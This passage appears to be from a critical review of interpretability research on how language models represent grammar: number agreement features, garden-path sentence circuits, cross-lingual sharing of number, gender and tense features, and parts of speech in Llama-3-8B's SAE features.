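Of the 15 different features in these results across the three models, 14 are higher on plural nouns. The exception is Llama's we:5548, which has a strength of 0.32 in both directions when the verb is inside the relative clause. Pythia also has some features higher on singular nouns, but they appeared only with long relative clauses.

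Singularising also usually works better than pluralising. This doesn't follow from plural marking, although Solinsky and Pakhomov treat it as further evidence that singular is the default. If each feature added a fixed amount per unit to the verb score, removing it from a plural noun and adding it to a singular one would give the same strength, so a difference means that features interact.

In Pythia, the singularising strengths of the eight features for agreement across a relative clause add up to 3.60, and the pluralising strengths to 0.79. Removing any one of the five strongest eliminates roughly half of the plural preference, but adding any one to a singular noun produces only 6% to 21% of it. A simple explanation is that later layers need several plural signals together before they strongly favour a plural verb, so removing one signal has a much larger effect than adding one.

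Nearly all of Llama's number features are plural, but its strongest feature has a larger effect when added to a singular noun than when removed from a plural one. The evidence for plural marking is therefore good in all three models, but whether adding or removing a feature has the larger effect seems to depend on the model.

### Privative and binary features

Solinsky and Pakhomov describe number in Pythia as privative rather than binary, using a distinction from linguistics. Harbour explains in *Valence and Atomic Number* (2011) that a binary feature has a plus value and a minus value, so *dogs* is [+plural] and *dog* is [−plural]. A privative feature is either present or absent, so *dogs* has [plural] while *dog* has no number feature, and the grammar interprets the absence as singular or leaves the number open.

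Linguists disagree about which system human languages use. The privative one is simpler, and the blog post *On the privativity of number and the possibility of negative feature specifications* summarises two arguments for it by the linguist Omer Preminger. When something prevents a verb from agreeing, the verb may appear in the third person singular but never in the plural. In some languages where a verb can agree with either its subject or its object, it agrees with whichever is plural, but no known language has the same preference for the singular.

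Harbour uses Kiowa, a Native American language, to argue for binary features. Kiowa nouns take a special suffix when their number conflicts with their class. The word for *fish* takes it in the plural, and the word for *stick* takes it in the singular. In Harbour's analysis, *stick* belongs to a class with the feature [−singular], which conflicts with the [+singular] of a single stick. A purely privative system has no [−singular] to cause the conflict. His three binary features allow 14 noun classes with distinct agreement patterns, and Kiowa and its relative Jemez together have exactly these 14.

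Plurals tend to have the extra ending, but that does not settle the question either. In *Markedness and the morphosemantics of binary number*, Francez accepts that singular nouns never have more overt marking than plurals in languages with two numbers, yet he argues that the classical privative account of markedness fails for number.

Testing whether a model uses a binary or a privative code requires comparing singular and plural nouns with words that have no number. A binary code could give plural nouns high values, singular nouns low values and words without number intermediate ones, whereas a privative code should treat singular nouns like words without number. Solinsky and Pakhomov measure a feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, which can give negative values, so a feature that is "high on plural and low on singular" could belong to either code.

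Yao and colleagues made the missing comparison in Pythia-1B, using 447 pairs of nouns and 144 words that are not nouns. All ten neurons in their circuit at the subject had high activations on plural nouns and activations near zero on everything else. One neuron in layer 5 averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on other words. The outputs of these neurons can hardly go below zero, so their inputs may still differ between singular nouns and other words, but later layers receive only the outputs, where that difference is nearly gone. This is the best evidence for a privative code on nouns, though it comes from a different model.

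After the noun, singular as well as plural seems to have its own features. Pythia-70M has features for singular subjects at the stop (2:attn:1119) and for singular verbs (wu:3016). Yao and colleagues also found neurons near the output that are active only after singular subjects, and others active only after plural ones. The singular features and neurons could truly encode singular, or they could be defaults that stay on unless a plural noun turns them off. These two possibilities look the same when the subject is an ordinary noun.

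A useful test would be a clause as subject, which takes a singular verb in English even when it contains no singular noun, as in *That the dogs barked is*. If 2:attn:1119 and wu:3016 were also high there, they would be defaults rather than copies of a singular feature on the noun.

The singular default could come from the training text. At steps 256 and 512 of training, Yao and colleagues' models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject was, which suggests they learned to favor singular forms in general before they learned agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite psychological and brain studies in which people process plural nouns as the marked case. They suggest the asymmetry is a property of the language that both people and models learn from.

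### Plural people and plural objects

Pythia's embedding dictionary has no single feature for plural nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked at the tokens with the highest values for three of the most prominent plural features and found that each feature covers a different area of meaning.

| Feature | Area of meaning | Some of the strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|
| we:108 | people and groups | *men*, *children*, *farmers*, *companies* |
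| we:1173 | objects | *balloons*, *trucks*, *pipes*, *batteries* |
| we:365 | arts, learning and religion | *museums*, *poems*, *monks*, *churches* |

The first of these is more than a spelling feature, because *men* and *children* don't end in *-s*. Spelling may still play a part in we:365, whose strongest tokens include the surnames *Davies* and *Richards*. The areas also overlap, since *teachers*, *artists* and *dancers* are among the strongest tokens for both we:108 and we:365, and *ghosts* is among those for both we:365 and we:1173.

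None of the three features covers the whole category "plural noun", since each favours only part of it. But their semantic labels are too narrow. The object feature, we:1173, has a singularising strength of 0.53 across relative clauses, the same as the people feature, even though the subjects in the published examples from this set are people. The same puzzle arises in Marks and colleagues' circuit, which has a node labelled "inanimate plural nouns".

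A likely explanation is that each of these directions combines a shared plural component with a topic component. The tokens with the highest values have both, so the topic stands out in a list of them. On *athletes*, the object feature would have a lower value that comes mostly from the plural component. Swapping the feature would still remove part of the information the verb depends on. This would also help explain why the strengths add up to far more than 1. One could check this by measuring the angles between the feature directions and testing whether the part they share is enough to change the verb.

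The split may also come from the dictionary, since SAEs can divide one property among several features. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect this happened with 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829, two plural-noun features whose effects on later features are almost identical. Gemma and Llama each have one dominant plural feature in all three sentence sets, although their dictionaries are larger. Solinsky and Pakhomov hope that number becomes simpler to trace as models grow, but three models from different families are too few to show a trend.

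## Clause boundaries in temporarily ambiguous sentences

The agreement prompts vary only the number of the first noun, so a feature that marks subjects could not enter the circuit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2025) applied feature circuits to garden-path sentences, where a noun's role is uncertain because the sentence at first suggests one structure and turns out to have another.

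### Three ambiguities and the tokens that reveal a reading

*The guitarist knew the song* could be a complete sentence, with *the song* as the object of *knew*. It could also continue with *was too long*, which makes *the song* the subject of a new clause. Most readers expect an object and slow down at *was*. Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 sentences, 24 for each of three ambiguities, from *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022).

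| Type | Fragment | Reading most people try first | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill | *bill* is the object of *signed*; a comma follows | *bill* starts the main clause; *was* follows |
| NP/S | The guitarist knew the song | *song* is the object of *knew*; a full stop follows | *song* starts an embedded clause; *was* follows |
| MV/RR | The woman brought the mail | *brought* is the main verb; a full stop follows | *brought the mail* modifies *woman*; *was* follows |

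Each abbreviation names two possible readings. In NP/Z, the verb takes either a noun phrase as its object or no object (zero). In NP/S, it takes either a noun phrase or a whole sentence. In MV/RR, the verb is either the main verb or part of a reduced relative clause, as when *the woman brought the mail* is short for *the woman who was brought the mail*.

Hanna and Mueller measured a model's reading as the probability of the comma or full stop minus the probability of *was*. To check this measure, they replaced the verb with one that allows only one reading, such as *rejected*, which needs an object, or *arrived*, which cannot have one. Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B both shifted toward the reading the verb allows. On the ambiguous fragments, both models preferred the object reading for NP/Z and the new clause for NP/S, the readings people also find easier.

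The measure is imperfect because it covers only two tokens. Given *After the politician arrived the bill*, Pythia assigned nearly equal probability to the comma and *was*, although only *was* fits. Writers would normally put a comma after *arrived*, and when it is included, the models assign *was* the higher probability. In MV/RR fragments such as *The woman shown the mail*, Pythia gave most of its probability to *to*, which fits neither reading better than the other. Hanna and Mueller therefore left this type out of most of their analyses.

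### Features for subjects, objects and the ends of clauses

The study used the Pythia dictionaries that Marks and colleagues had trained for agreement, and Gemma Scope for Gemma. It estimated each feature's effect by setting the feature to zero, without a second prompt for comparison, so a feature that fires equally on every sentence can enter the circuit.

| Model | Ambiguity | Features | Faithfulness |
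|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70M | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

Most features in Pythia's circuits respond to a single word and are in the embeddings or the first two layers. Higher layers have groups of features for subject nouns, object nouns and the ends of subordinate clauses. The NP/S circuit also has a group for verbs that take a clause, such as *knew*. Some features at *the* distinguish a coming subject from a coming object before the noun appears. These four Pythia features, all from the residual stream, illustrate the range (the first number is the layer).

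| Feature | Label | Text on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0/8234 | the word *the* | *the variant commonly in use is the Category 5e specification* |
| 3/835 | subjects of embedded clauses | *would determine if a complaint has merit* |
| 4/8505 | objects and nouns in prepositional phrases | *He left the hotel shortly after midnight* |
| 4/14907 | ends of subordinate clauses | *after years of watching youtube videos on that topic* |

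The scores of the syntactic features fit their labels. Subject features favour *was*, and object features favour the comma or full stop. Hanna and Mueller suggest that feature 4/8505 may reflect the general concept of accusative case, because English uses *him* rather than *he* both as the object of a verb and after a preposition. Universal Dependencies gives these two uses different relations, so the feature would match accusative case better than "object".

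The label of 4/14907 is less convincing. The example in the table is a prepositional phrase, not a subordinate clause, and a comma follows it in the original text. The feature might only predict a comma after the opening part of a sentence. Since the NP/Z score compares a comma with *was*, such a feature would enter the circuit whether or not it represents clauses. One could test this with *They left after the politician signed the bill*, where the clause ends but a full stop is more likely than a comma. A feature for the ends of clauses should still fire on *bill*.

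The faithfulness scores are hard to interpret. A score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference differs from the fully ablated model's by about three and a half times as much as the full model's does. Hanna and Mueller think this is because the circuit lacks many features that favour the object reading. The formula may also inflate the score, because they compute a ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios. In an invented example, ablating everything changes the full model's preference by 2.0 on one sentence and 0.1 on another, while the circuit recovers 0.4 and 0.7. The ratios are 0.2 and 7, which average 3.6, although the circuit recovers only 52% of the total change. This problem is especially likely with ambiguous sentences, because a model may have almost no preference between the two readings.

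Two of Hanna and Mueller's choices also favour high scores. They found and scored the circuits on the same sentences, and they automatically included all features of the earliest layers (the embeddings and layer 0 in Pythia, layers 0 to 2 in Gemma). Even so, the circuits needed many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma to get close to a faithfulness of 1. The labelled circuits are therefore a selection of influential features, not an account of how either model arrives at a reading.

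### Switching a reading by hand

To test the labels, Hanna and Mueller changed three groups of features together. For NP/Z in Pythia, they tried to produce the new-clause reading by setting the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at *bill*. To move the end of the clause, they set the clause-end features to 2.0 at *signed* and to 0 at *bill*. For NP/S, they reversed the subject and object settings and switched off the features for verbs that take a clause.

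Both interventions reversed Pythia's average preference, while changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. The result also held on a larger set of 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences, which is good evidence that the features generalize beyond the few dozen sentences used to find them.

The size of the edits weakens the result somewhat. Hanna and Mueller report average activations between 0.27 and 0.41 for these kinds of features on ambiguous sentences, so the edited value of 2.0 is about five to seven times the usual strength. Solinsky and Pakhomov had found a feature in the same model that promoted plural verbs at a high setting, although the model did not use it for the agreement in question. A gentler test would copy the features' values from the matching sentence with *arrived* or *rejected*.

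In Gemma, Hanna and Mueller set features to 100, which they consider possible in normal operation because this model's activations are much larger. On NP/S sentences, the probability of a full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of *was* fell to 0.000000001. The edit clearly suppressed *was*. It is uncertain whether it also produced an object reading, because a model with that reading should often end the sentence there, and the probability of a full stop was still below half a percent.

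Changing the clause-end features at *signed* is potentially the most informative edit. The model predicts the comma or *was* two words later, so any effect on that prediction must pass through attention, and a feature that only predicted the token right after *signed* would probably have no effect. But Hanna and Mueller changed all three groups of features at once, so the contribution of this group is unknown.

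### Grammatical function or shallow cues?

Hanna and Mueller conclude that the models use both syntactic features and irrelevant heuristics. Their evidence for heuristics is that many influential features fire on words such as *the*, which should not favour either reading, and that others have no clear interpretation. The word features are weak evidence, because any mechanism that identifies *the bill* as an object must first detect the words, and removing *the* from the input would disturb even a perfect parser. The large number of word features also results partly from comparing with zero instead of using a minimal pair such as *signed* and *arrived*.

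The uninterpretable features are a more serious problem, because some of them may be shallow cues that nobody has recognised. For example, a model could learn that sentences beginning with *After* usually have a comma within the next ten words. This would help it predict the comma without representing grammatical objects.

*Priors in Time* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that dictionary features represent structure. It uses SAEs from layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B to compare feature strengths across the words of sentences such as *The old man the boat*, in which *man* is the verb. Grouping the words by the similarity of their features gave a tree that followed the misleading reading. An alternative method, which separates the part of an activation that earlier tokens predict from the part that is new, grouped the words according to the correct parse.

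This result can be consistent with Hanna and Mueller's, because a subject noun and its verb could each have a feature for its own role, and these features would not make the two words similar. Similarity between words is therefore a poor test for features of grammatical function. But the result suggests that SAE features mostly describe the current word and its immediate surroundings. If so, they would be better at marking *bill* as an object than at representing its link to *signed*.

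### One reading or several

Hanna and Mueller count a model as holding several readings if an ambiguous fragment activates features for more than one of them. In the upper half of Pythia, more than 50% of the features for each reading were active on both NP/Z and NP/S sentences, so at least some sentences must have activated features for both readings.

That result partly follows from the method. A feature that is inactive on every sentence has no effect when set to zero, so every feature in the circuit must be active on at least one sentence. If the circuit contains both subject and object features, both kinds must be active somewhere in the data. A more informative measurement would be how far the subject features fall when *signed* is replaced with *rejected*. If they stay active, they cannot be evidence of a second reading.

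The second line of evidence comes from structural probes, classifiers that read a parse tree from a model's activations. The original version learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j,$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the activations at the two words and the links are those of the dependency tree. That probe assumes a complete sentence. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, developed probes for unfinished ones. Their best probe imitates a parser that keeps a stack of partial trees and repeatedly chooses one of three actions. With *signed* and *bill* on top of the stack, it can make *bill* a dependent of *signed*, make *signed* a dependent of *bill*, or read the next word. A small neural network computes the probability of each action from the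 activations at the two words.

Hanna and Mueller trained such probes for Pythia on parsed newspaper text. They treated the first action as the object reading and the third as the new-clause reading. The probes favoured the object reading for NP/Z and the new-clause reading for NP/S, as the model's predictions do. The probes also gave moderate probability to the other reading in every layer except the last, where they performed poorly.

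The probability of the second reading is again hard to interpret. Once the parser attaches *bill* to *signed*, *bill* leaves the stack and can no longer receive dependents. In *After the politician signed the bill that the senate passed*, the parser must therefore read on before attaching *bill*, even though *bill* is the object. This means some probability of reading on is correct under the object reading too. Hanna and Mueller also ran the probes on the unambiguous sentences and found that both actions usually kept some probability. So a model can produce a mixed probe result without holding two parses.

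Comparing the probes with the circuits is more useful. Hanna and Mueller searched for the features that most influence the probe's choice and checked how many of the circuit's features were among them. The share was 60–80% in the embeddings and 35–45% in layers 3 and 4, while random features would have almost no overlap. This makes it more likely that the probe and the model's output depend on some of the same information, rather than the probe reading information that plays no part in the prediction.

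Agreement between the two does not prove that this information is syntactic. The overlap is highest in the embeddings, where features mostly detect words, and knowing that the verb is *rejected* helps predict both an object link and a comma. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested related probes on larger models and found that the probes tend to link nearby words. A distance of three words reduced accuracy on subject–verb links by 0.4. This bias could favour an object link in *signed the bill*, but distance alone cannot explain Hanna and Mueller's results, because their probes favoured no link in *knew the song*, where the distance is the same.

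There is also evidence that the probed information can affect predictions. Eisape and colleagues edited GPT-2's activations to make one parse more probable according to the probe. Continuations that matched that parse became more likely, by about eightfold in the layer with the clearest effect, though the effects were generally small.

The features and probes are better evidence for a graded preference than for two separate parses. A model that predicts the next word has to allow for both a comma and *was*, and features for both would be active even if it never represented two complete trees. Holding several readings also doesn't seem to explain why garden-path effects are much smaller in models than in people. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) restricted the number of parses in models that build explicit trees. This made the effects larger, but they remained orders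 of magnitude smaller than in people, even when the model had to start with the wrong parse.

### After the sentence turns out otherwise

People who have read *The boy fed the chicken smiled* often answer yes to *Did the boy feed the chicken?*, although someone fed the chicken to the boy. Hanna and Mueller used such questions to test whether a model revises its reading. They say a model repairs its reading if it reuses the earlier subject and object features after the surprising word. It reanalyses the sentence if it relies only on neutral features, such as those for words, and possibly builds new syntactic ones.

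Pythia scored 50%, which is chance. Gemma answered 83.3% of the NP/S questions and 70.9% of the NP/Z questions correctly. The features that influenced its answers had almost no overlap with those in the earlier circuits (0% for NP/S and 0.2% for NP/Z). Many of them promoted *Yes* and fired on phrases such as *Of course*. Hanna and Mueller conclude that Gemma neither repairs nor reanalyses in the human sense, because it does not reuse the earlier syntactic features and they found no influential new ones.

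However, the search may have been unable to find syntactic features. Its score was the probability of *Yes* minus that of *No*, and each sentence had two questions, one with the correct answer *Yes* and one with the correct answer *No*. A feature for the correct reading should promote *Yes* for *Did the boy smile?* and *No* for *Did the boy feed the chicken?* If Hanna and Mueller averaged over both questions, these effects would cancel, and features that always promote *Yes* would remain. Scoring the correct answer against the incorrect one would avoid this cancellation.

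Their ablations avoid that problem because they measure accuracy. Removing the ten strongest features for either reading of NP/S or NP/Z changed accuracy on the same type of sentence by at most one question out of 48. The largest changes came from removing features for the MV/RR ambiguity. Gemma answered four more NP/Z questions correctly without the features that favour the first reading, and five fewer without those that favour the other. Both changes are in the direction expected if the features mattered, but they are too small to support a conclusion.

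Asking questions may also be the wrong way to test what a model retains. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) measured how garden-path sentences affect later text in 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters. After *While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods*, the models were more likely to treat the noun in a fragment like *While the nurse washed the baby* as an object. The odds were roughly double those after control sentences, and this effect was 76% of that produced by a sentence whose noun really is an object. Sentences with a larger effect did not tend to produce more wrong answers to questions about nouns like *the deer*.

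The effect can persist because *ran* cannot change the activations at *the deer*, and later tokens can still attend to them. Ding replaced these activations with those from a version of the sentence with a comma after *hunted*, which makes *the deer* clearly a subject. This left 37% of the effect across nine models, and almost none in the two largest. Replacing the main clause's activations left the effect intact. Those activations had a separate effect, making the models less surprised by the next garden-path sentence. A model can therefore process the rest of the sentence correctly while the abandoned reading remains available at the noun.

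Ding used a linear probe rather than a dictionary. The probe could distinguish subjects from objects at *the deer* with 96–99% accuracy, even when it had to generalise from phrases without a preceding comma to phrases with one. But in six of seven models, shifting the activations along the probe's direction removed less of the effect than replacing them. Grammatical role seems to occupy more than one direction, so a single feature for subjects or objects would probably capture only part of it.

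## Number, gender and tense features shared across languages

The circuits described so far all come from English sentences, where a feature for plural nouns is easy to confuse with one for the ending *-s*. Other languages form plurals differently, as in German *Bücher* and Turkish *kitaplar*, which both mean *books*. A feature that fires on all three words can't be a feature for one ending, although it could still represent the idea of several things rather than grammatical number.

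### One number signal for English and Spanish

An early comparison, Ferrando and Costa-jussà's *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024), studied the attention heads and MLP neurons of Gemma 2B (an older model than Gemma-2-2B) without using a dictionary. It measured each component's indirect effect on the choice of verb, using minimal pairs in English and in Spanish. The English sentences were of the type *The executive that embarrassed the manager has*, and the Spanish ones of the type *El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante era* ("The engineer who helped the singer was").

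In both languages, the same attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect at the last token. The MLP of that layer then used the head's output, mostly through a single hidden neuron. Neurons in Gemma's MLPs can have negative activations. This neuron's activation is positive after plural subjects, where it promotes *are* and *were*, and negative after singular subjects, where it promotes *is* and *has*. Each number therefore has its own signal, unlike in the English noun features of Solinsky and Pakhomov, where plural is the marked number.

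English and Spanish could use the same head but different signals. To test this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the head's outputs on 50 English examples and found the direction along which they varied most, which separated singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction to the head's output on Spanish sentences flipped the preferred verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, the singular forms *era*, *es* and *fue* dropped out of the ten most likely next tokens, the plural forms *son* and *eran* entered, and most of the other words stayed.

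This is good evidence for a shared signal, even though the edit was large (the added vector was as long as the head's whole output). But the sharing was incomplete, because the last layer's MLP contributed more in Spanish than in English, and one of its neurons fires only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, French and Portuguese. The study covered only one model and two related languages.

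### From treebank labels to shared features

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) extended the question to 23 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Turkish, and to categories such as gender and tense. They compared Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, with Aya-23-8B, which was built for these 23 languages.

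For each model, they trained one SAE on the residual stream at layer 16, about halfway through. Each SAE has 32,768 features and was trained on 250 million tokens of The Pile, which is mostly English. The SAEs are gated, so each computes whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is. Without this separation, a penalty on total strength makes the strengths too low. To check the Llama SAE on other languages, they compared the loss with reconstructed activations to the loss with activations set to zero. The reconstructions kept 93% of the original activations' reduction in loss relative to zeroed activations in English and French, 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese.

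The grammatical labels come from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, where each word has a part of speech and properties such as plural, feminine or past. The search for features had three steps:

1. For each category and language, they summed the activations of all tokens in a sentence and trained a linear classifier to predict the category from the sum.
2. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature influences the classifier's output.
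3. They kept the 32 most influential features for each classifier and compared these sets between languages.

If $A$ and $B$ are the sets for two languages, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If Spanish and Turkish shared 16 plural features, for instance, the two sets would together contain 48 different features, and the overlap would be 33%.

The overlap reached 50% for some categories and was mostly similar in the two models. One Llama feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Other features fire on plural nouns or past-tense verbs in several languages. Few features are this widespread, and most are influential in only a few languages.

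Classifiers for different categories also share features, so the near-zero overlap expected between two random sets of 32 features is too low a baseline. Brinkmann and colleagues found an average overlap of 13.9% between the shared features of different categories, and 40.6% between singular and masculine. They attribute the higher figure to words that express both, such as the French pronoun *il*. Classifying whole sentences probably contributes too, since a sentence with a masculine noun usually also has a singular one. Sentence length may be another confound, because the summed activations grow with length and long sentences are more likely to contain a plural noun. Even a feature for commas could therefore help predict plurals in every language.

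### Removing features and changing translations

To test how much the classifiers depend on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues zeroed every feature in the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama, average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so removing the rest made little further difference.

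This does not show that wide sharing makes a feature important, because the researchers ranked features partly by the strength of their effect. The top quarter therefore contained strong features as well as widespread ones. The requirement of only two languages is also easy to meet when the set includes close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese. The classifiers are separate from the model, and the researchers noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the text that Llama wrote.

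In the translation experiment, Llama translated short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish, with two example translations in the prompt. During generation, the researchers set one feature for number, gender or tense to a multiple of its highest activation on ordinary text. Setting the plural feature high, for example, should turn a French translation of *The scientist discovers* into the French for *The scientists discover*. They then ran the model on the translations without any intervention and used the classifiers to check whether the number, gender or tense had changed.

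With 64 examples per setting, editing one feature often changed the intended category, but for some categories it often failed to. The other categories rarely changed. The researchers sensibly checked the finished text in a separate run, so the edited activations could not influence the classifier directly. However, they had to tune the strength for each category and language, and some edits made the model write nonsense. The experiment shows that one direction can promote plural words in several languages, but not that Llama normally relies on it.

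### Agreement features in six languages

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, use a method closer to the agreement circuit work in the earlier sections, because they rank features by their effect on whether the model predicts a correct or an incorrect verb. They studied BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, with a crosscoder, a variant of an SAE that learns one dictionary for several versions of a model. They trained the crosscoder on the model's middle layer after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training, using text in several languages.

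These four features come from a test on English and French agreement. The last column shows how each feature's effect divides among the three versions.

| Label | Languages in the strongest examples | Share of effect at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| main verbs | English | 78%, 14%, 7% |
| words for "boss" | English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 36%, 36%, 28% |
| relative pronouns | Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 35%, 32%, 32% |
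| proper names | all six languages | 5%, 31%, 64% |

The relative-pronoun feature fires on *that*, *who*, *que* and their Arabic equivalent, so it matches a grammatical category better than any feature tied to the English word *that*. The "boss" feature is also shared across languages, but it tracks the noun's meaning. Bayazit and colleagues suspect it ranks highly because that noun is common in their test sentences.

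They also counted how many of the ten most influential features for number agreement each pair of languages shared. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared considerably more after training on 341 billion tokens than after 55 billion, though accuracy hardly changed. BLOOM could evidently choose the right verb with fewer shared features.

Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages. Most of the features Hindi did share were for punctuation and brackets, so overlap alone doesn't show that languages share grammatical features. The same caution applies to the 50% figure, because Brinkmann and colleagues inspected only some of the features they counted. The features specific to Hindi carried more information about the object and about verbal aspect (whether an action is complete). This fits Hindi grammar, in which aspect helps determine whether the verb agrees with the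 object.

The lower overlap could also come from the writing system. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons and SAE features that fire mainly on one language. They found largely separate sets for Hindi in its own script and the same sentences in Latin letters. Their search excluded features common to many languages, so the result doesn't rule out a shared plural feature. Repeating the agreement test on Hindi in Latin letters would show how much of the gap is due to script.

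### Does the sharing come from English?

If a model learned grammar mainly from English, it might describe other languages in English terms. The similar results for Llama and Aya are evidence against this. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested it more directly by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 90% to 20%, and one further model saw no English at all. They scored each transcoder feature by how evenly it fires across the languages:

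$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{l} p_l \ln p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in language $l$. A feature that is equally common in all five languages scores 1, one that is equally common in just two scores 0.43, and one confined to a single language scores 0.

In all the 12-layer models, including the one without English, the most multilingual features were in the middle layers. Sharing therefore doesn't require English, but English does influence it. As its share of the data rose, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84%. The multilinguality score doesn't show whether a feature is grammatical, since a comma feature could also get a 1. In Harrasse and colleagues' graphs for individual prompts, the circuits for determiners (words like *the*) stayed largely language-specific.

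The dictionary can add its own English bias. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that SAEs trained only on English represent rare, language-specific features weakly or lose them. Ranking the features then misses whatever the SAE left in its reconstruction error. Brinkmann and colleagues trained both of their SAEs on The Pile, which is mostly English, so their figures may overstate how much features are shared across languages in both Llama and Aya. Repeating the analysis with SAEs trained on text balanced across languages would test this.

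Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoid dictionaries, partly because SAEs can give different features each time they are trained. They learn a single direction from labelled minimal pairs such as *The man near the cabinet is* and *The men near the cabinet are*. If $b$ and $s$ are the activations at the same place in the two sentences, they replace $b$ with

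$$b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

and adjust the unit vector $a$ until the model switches to the other verb. They then apply the direction from one language to sentences in another.

Across four models, directions for number agreement and pronoun gender also worked in other languages, significantly better than in control tasks. In mGPT, a model trained on 61 languages, the amount of training text in a language was only weakly correlated with how well its number direction transferred to other languages (0.18) or theirs to it (0.25). For gender, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.77. These correlations are imprecise because they cover at most 13 languages, but the ones for number do not suggest that the languages with the most data dominate.

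### Grammatical plural or "more than one"?

A shared direction might only swap *is* for *are* and do the same with their translations. Boguraev and colleagues tested this by scoring the same directions on words they had not used in training, and the directions still worked. They also found more transfer between languages with similar syntax, and take this as further evidence that the directions don't just swap translated words. That argument is weaker, because their measurements show that languages with similar syntax also tend to share more related words.

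Shared meaning is harder to exclude as an explanation. *The men* is grammatically plural and also refers to several people, and changing *scientist* to *scientists* in a translation changes both the grammar and the meaning. The same problem affects gender, because the translation experiment used names such as *Sam* and *Sarah*. The choice between *he* and *she* therefore depended on what the model had learned about people, not on the grammatical gender of any noun.

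The two explanations make different predictions when grammar and meaning differ. Turkish nouns stay singular after a numeral, so "two books" is *iki kitap*, literally "two book". A feature for grammatical plural should not activate on *kitap* here, while a feature for "more than one" should. Similarly, the word for "moon" is feminine in French (*la lune*) and masculine in German (*der Mond*). Meaning also does not determine the choice between the Spanish articles *el* and *la* before nouns for most objects, a choice that another study traces in Qwen-3. The gender feature shared by 15 languages would be strong evidence for an abstract category if it followed grammatical gender on such nouns. Closely related languages would make this test too easy. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) warns that its results for Spanish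 and French may reflect the masculine–feminine system the two languages share.

"I speak" and "she speaks" are *hablo* and *habla* in Spanish, but Swedish uses *talar* for both, although the difference in meaning is the same. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compared which attention heads matter for producing present-tense verbs in 29 languages. Languages whose verbs change with the subject were more similar to each other in this respect than to languages like Swedish. English was closer to the first group when the comparison involved the third person singular, the only form with an ending. This suggests that the heads don't respond only to the meaning of the subject, since the presence of an ending would then make no difference.

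The comparison isn't quite fair, though. The researchers measured how much each attention head restores the correct verb's score after a change of subject. In Swedish, the verb form doesn't change with the subject, so there may be little to restore, and the measured effects could be mostly noise. That would also explain why languages without agreement endings barely resembled each other. The prompts were unusual too, since they explicitly asked for the "conjugation of the verb".

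Arabic would allow a sharper test because it has a separate dual form for exactly two things, where English uses the plural. A feature for "more than one" should fire on both Arabic duals and plurals, whereas a feature for the Arabic plural should fire only on plurals. Boguraev and colleagues name the dual as a problem their method can't resolve. Their number results can't provide indirect evidence either, because the only non-Indo-European languages in their study are Chinese, Japanese and Korean, whose verbs don't agree in number.

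## Parts of speech among the features of Llama-3-8B

Every word in a treebank has a part of speech, while only some have number or gender, so researchers can use parts of speech to check a dictionary against all the words of a text. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama-3-8B in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, using the 17 parts of speech of Universal Dependencies. They found that each part of speech corresponds to a group of features rather than a single feature of its own, and that the groups overlap.

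### From tags to groups of features

The text comes from GUM, an English treebank of 252,284 tokens that covers news, academic writing, legal documents and social media, among other genres. The SAE has 131,072 features and takes the residual stream at layer 30, close to the output, as input. When Llama's tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, the study uses only the features at the first piece. At that point the model may not have processed an ending such as *-ness* or *-ly*, so the results could understate the information it encodes about long words.

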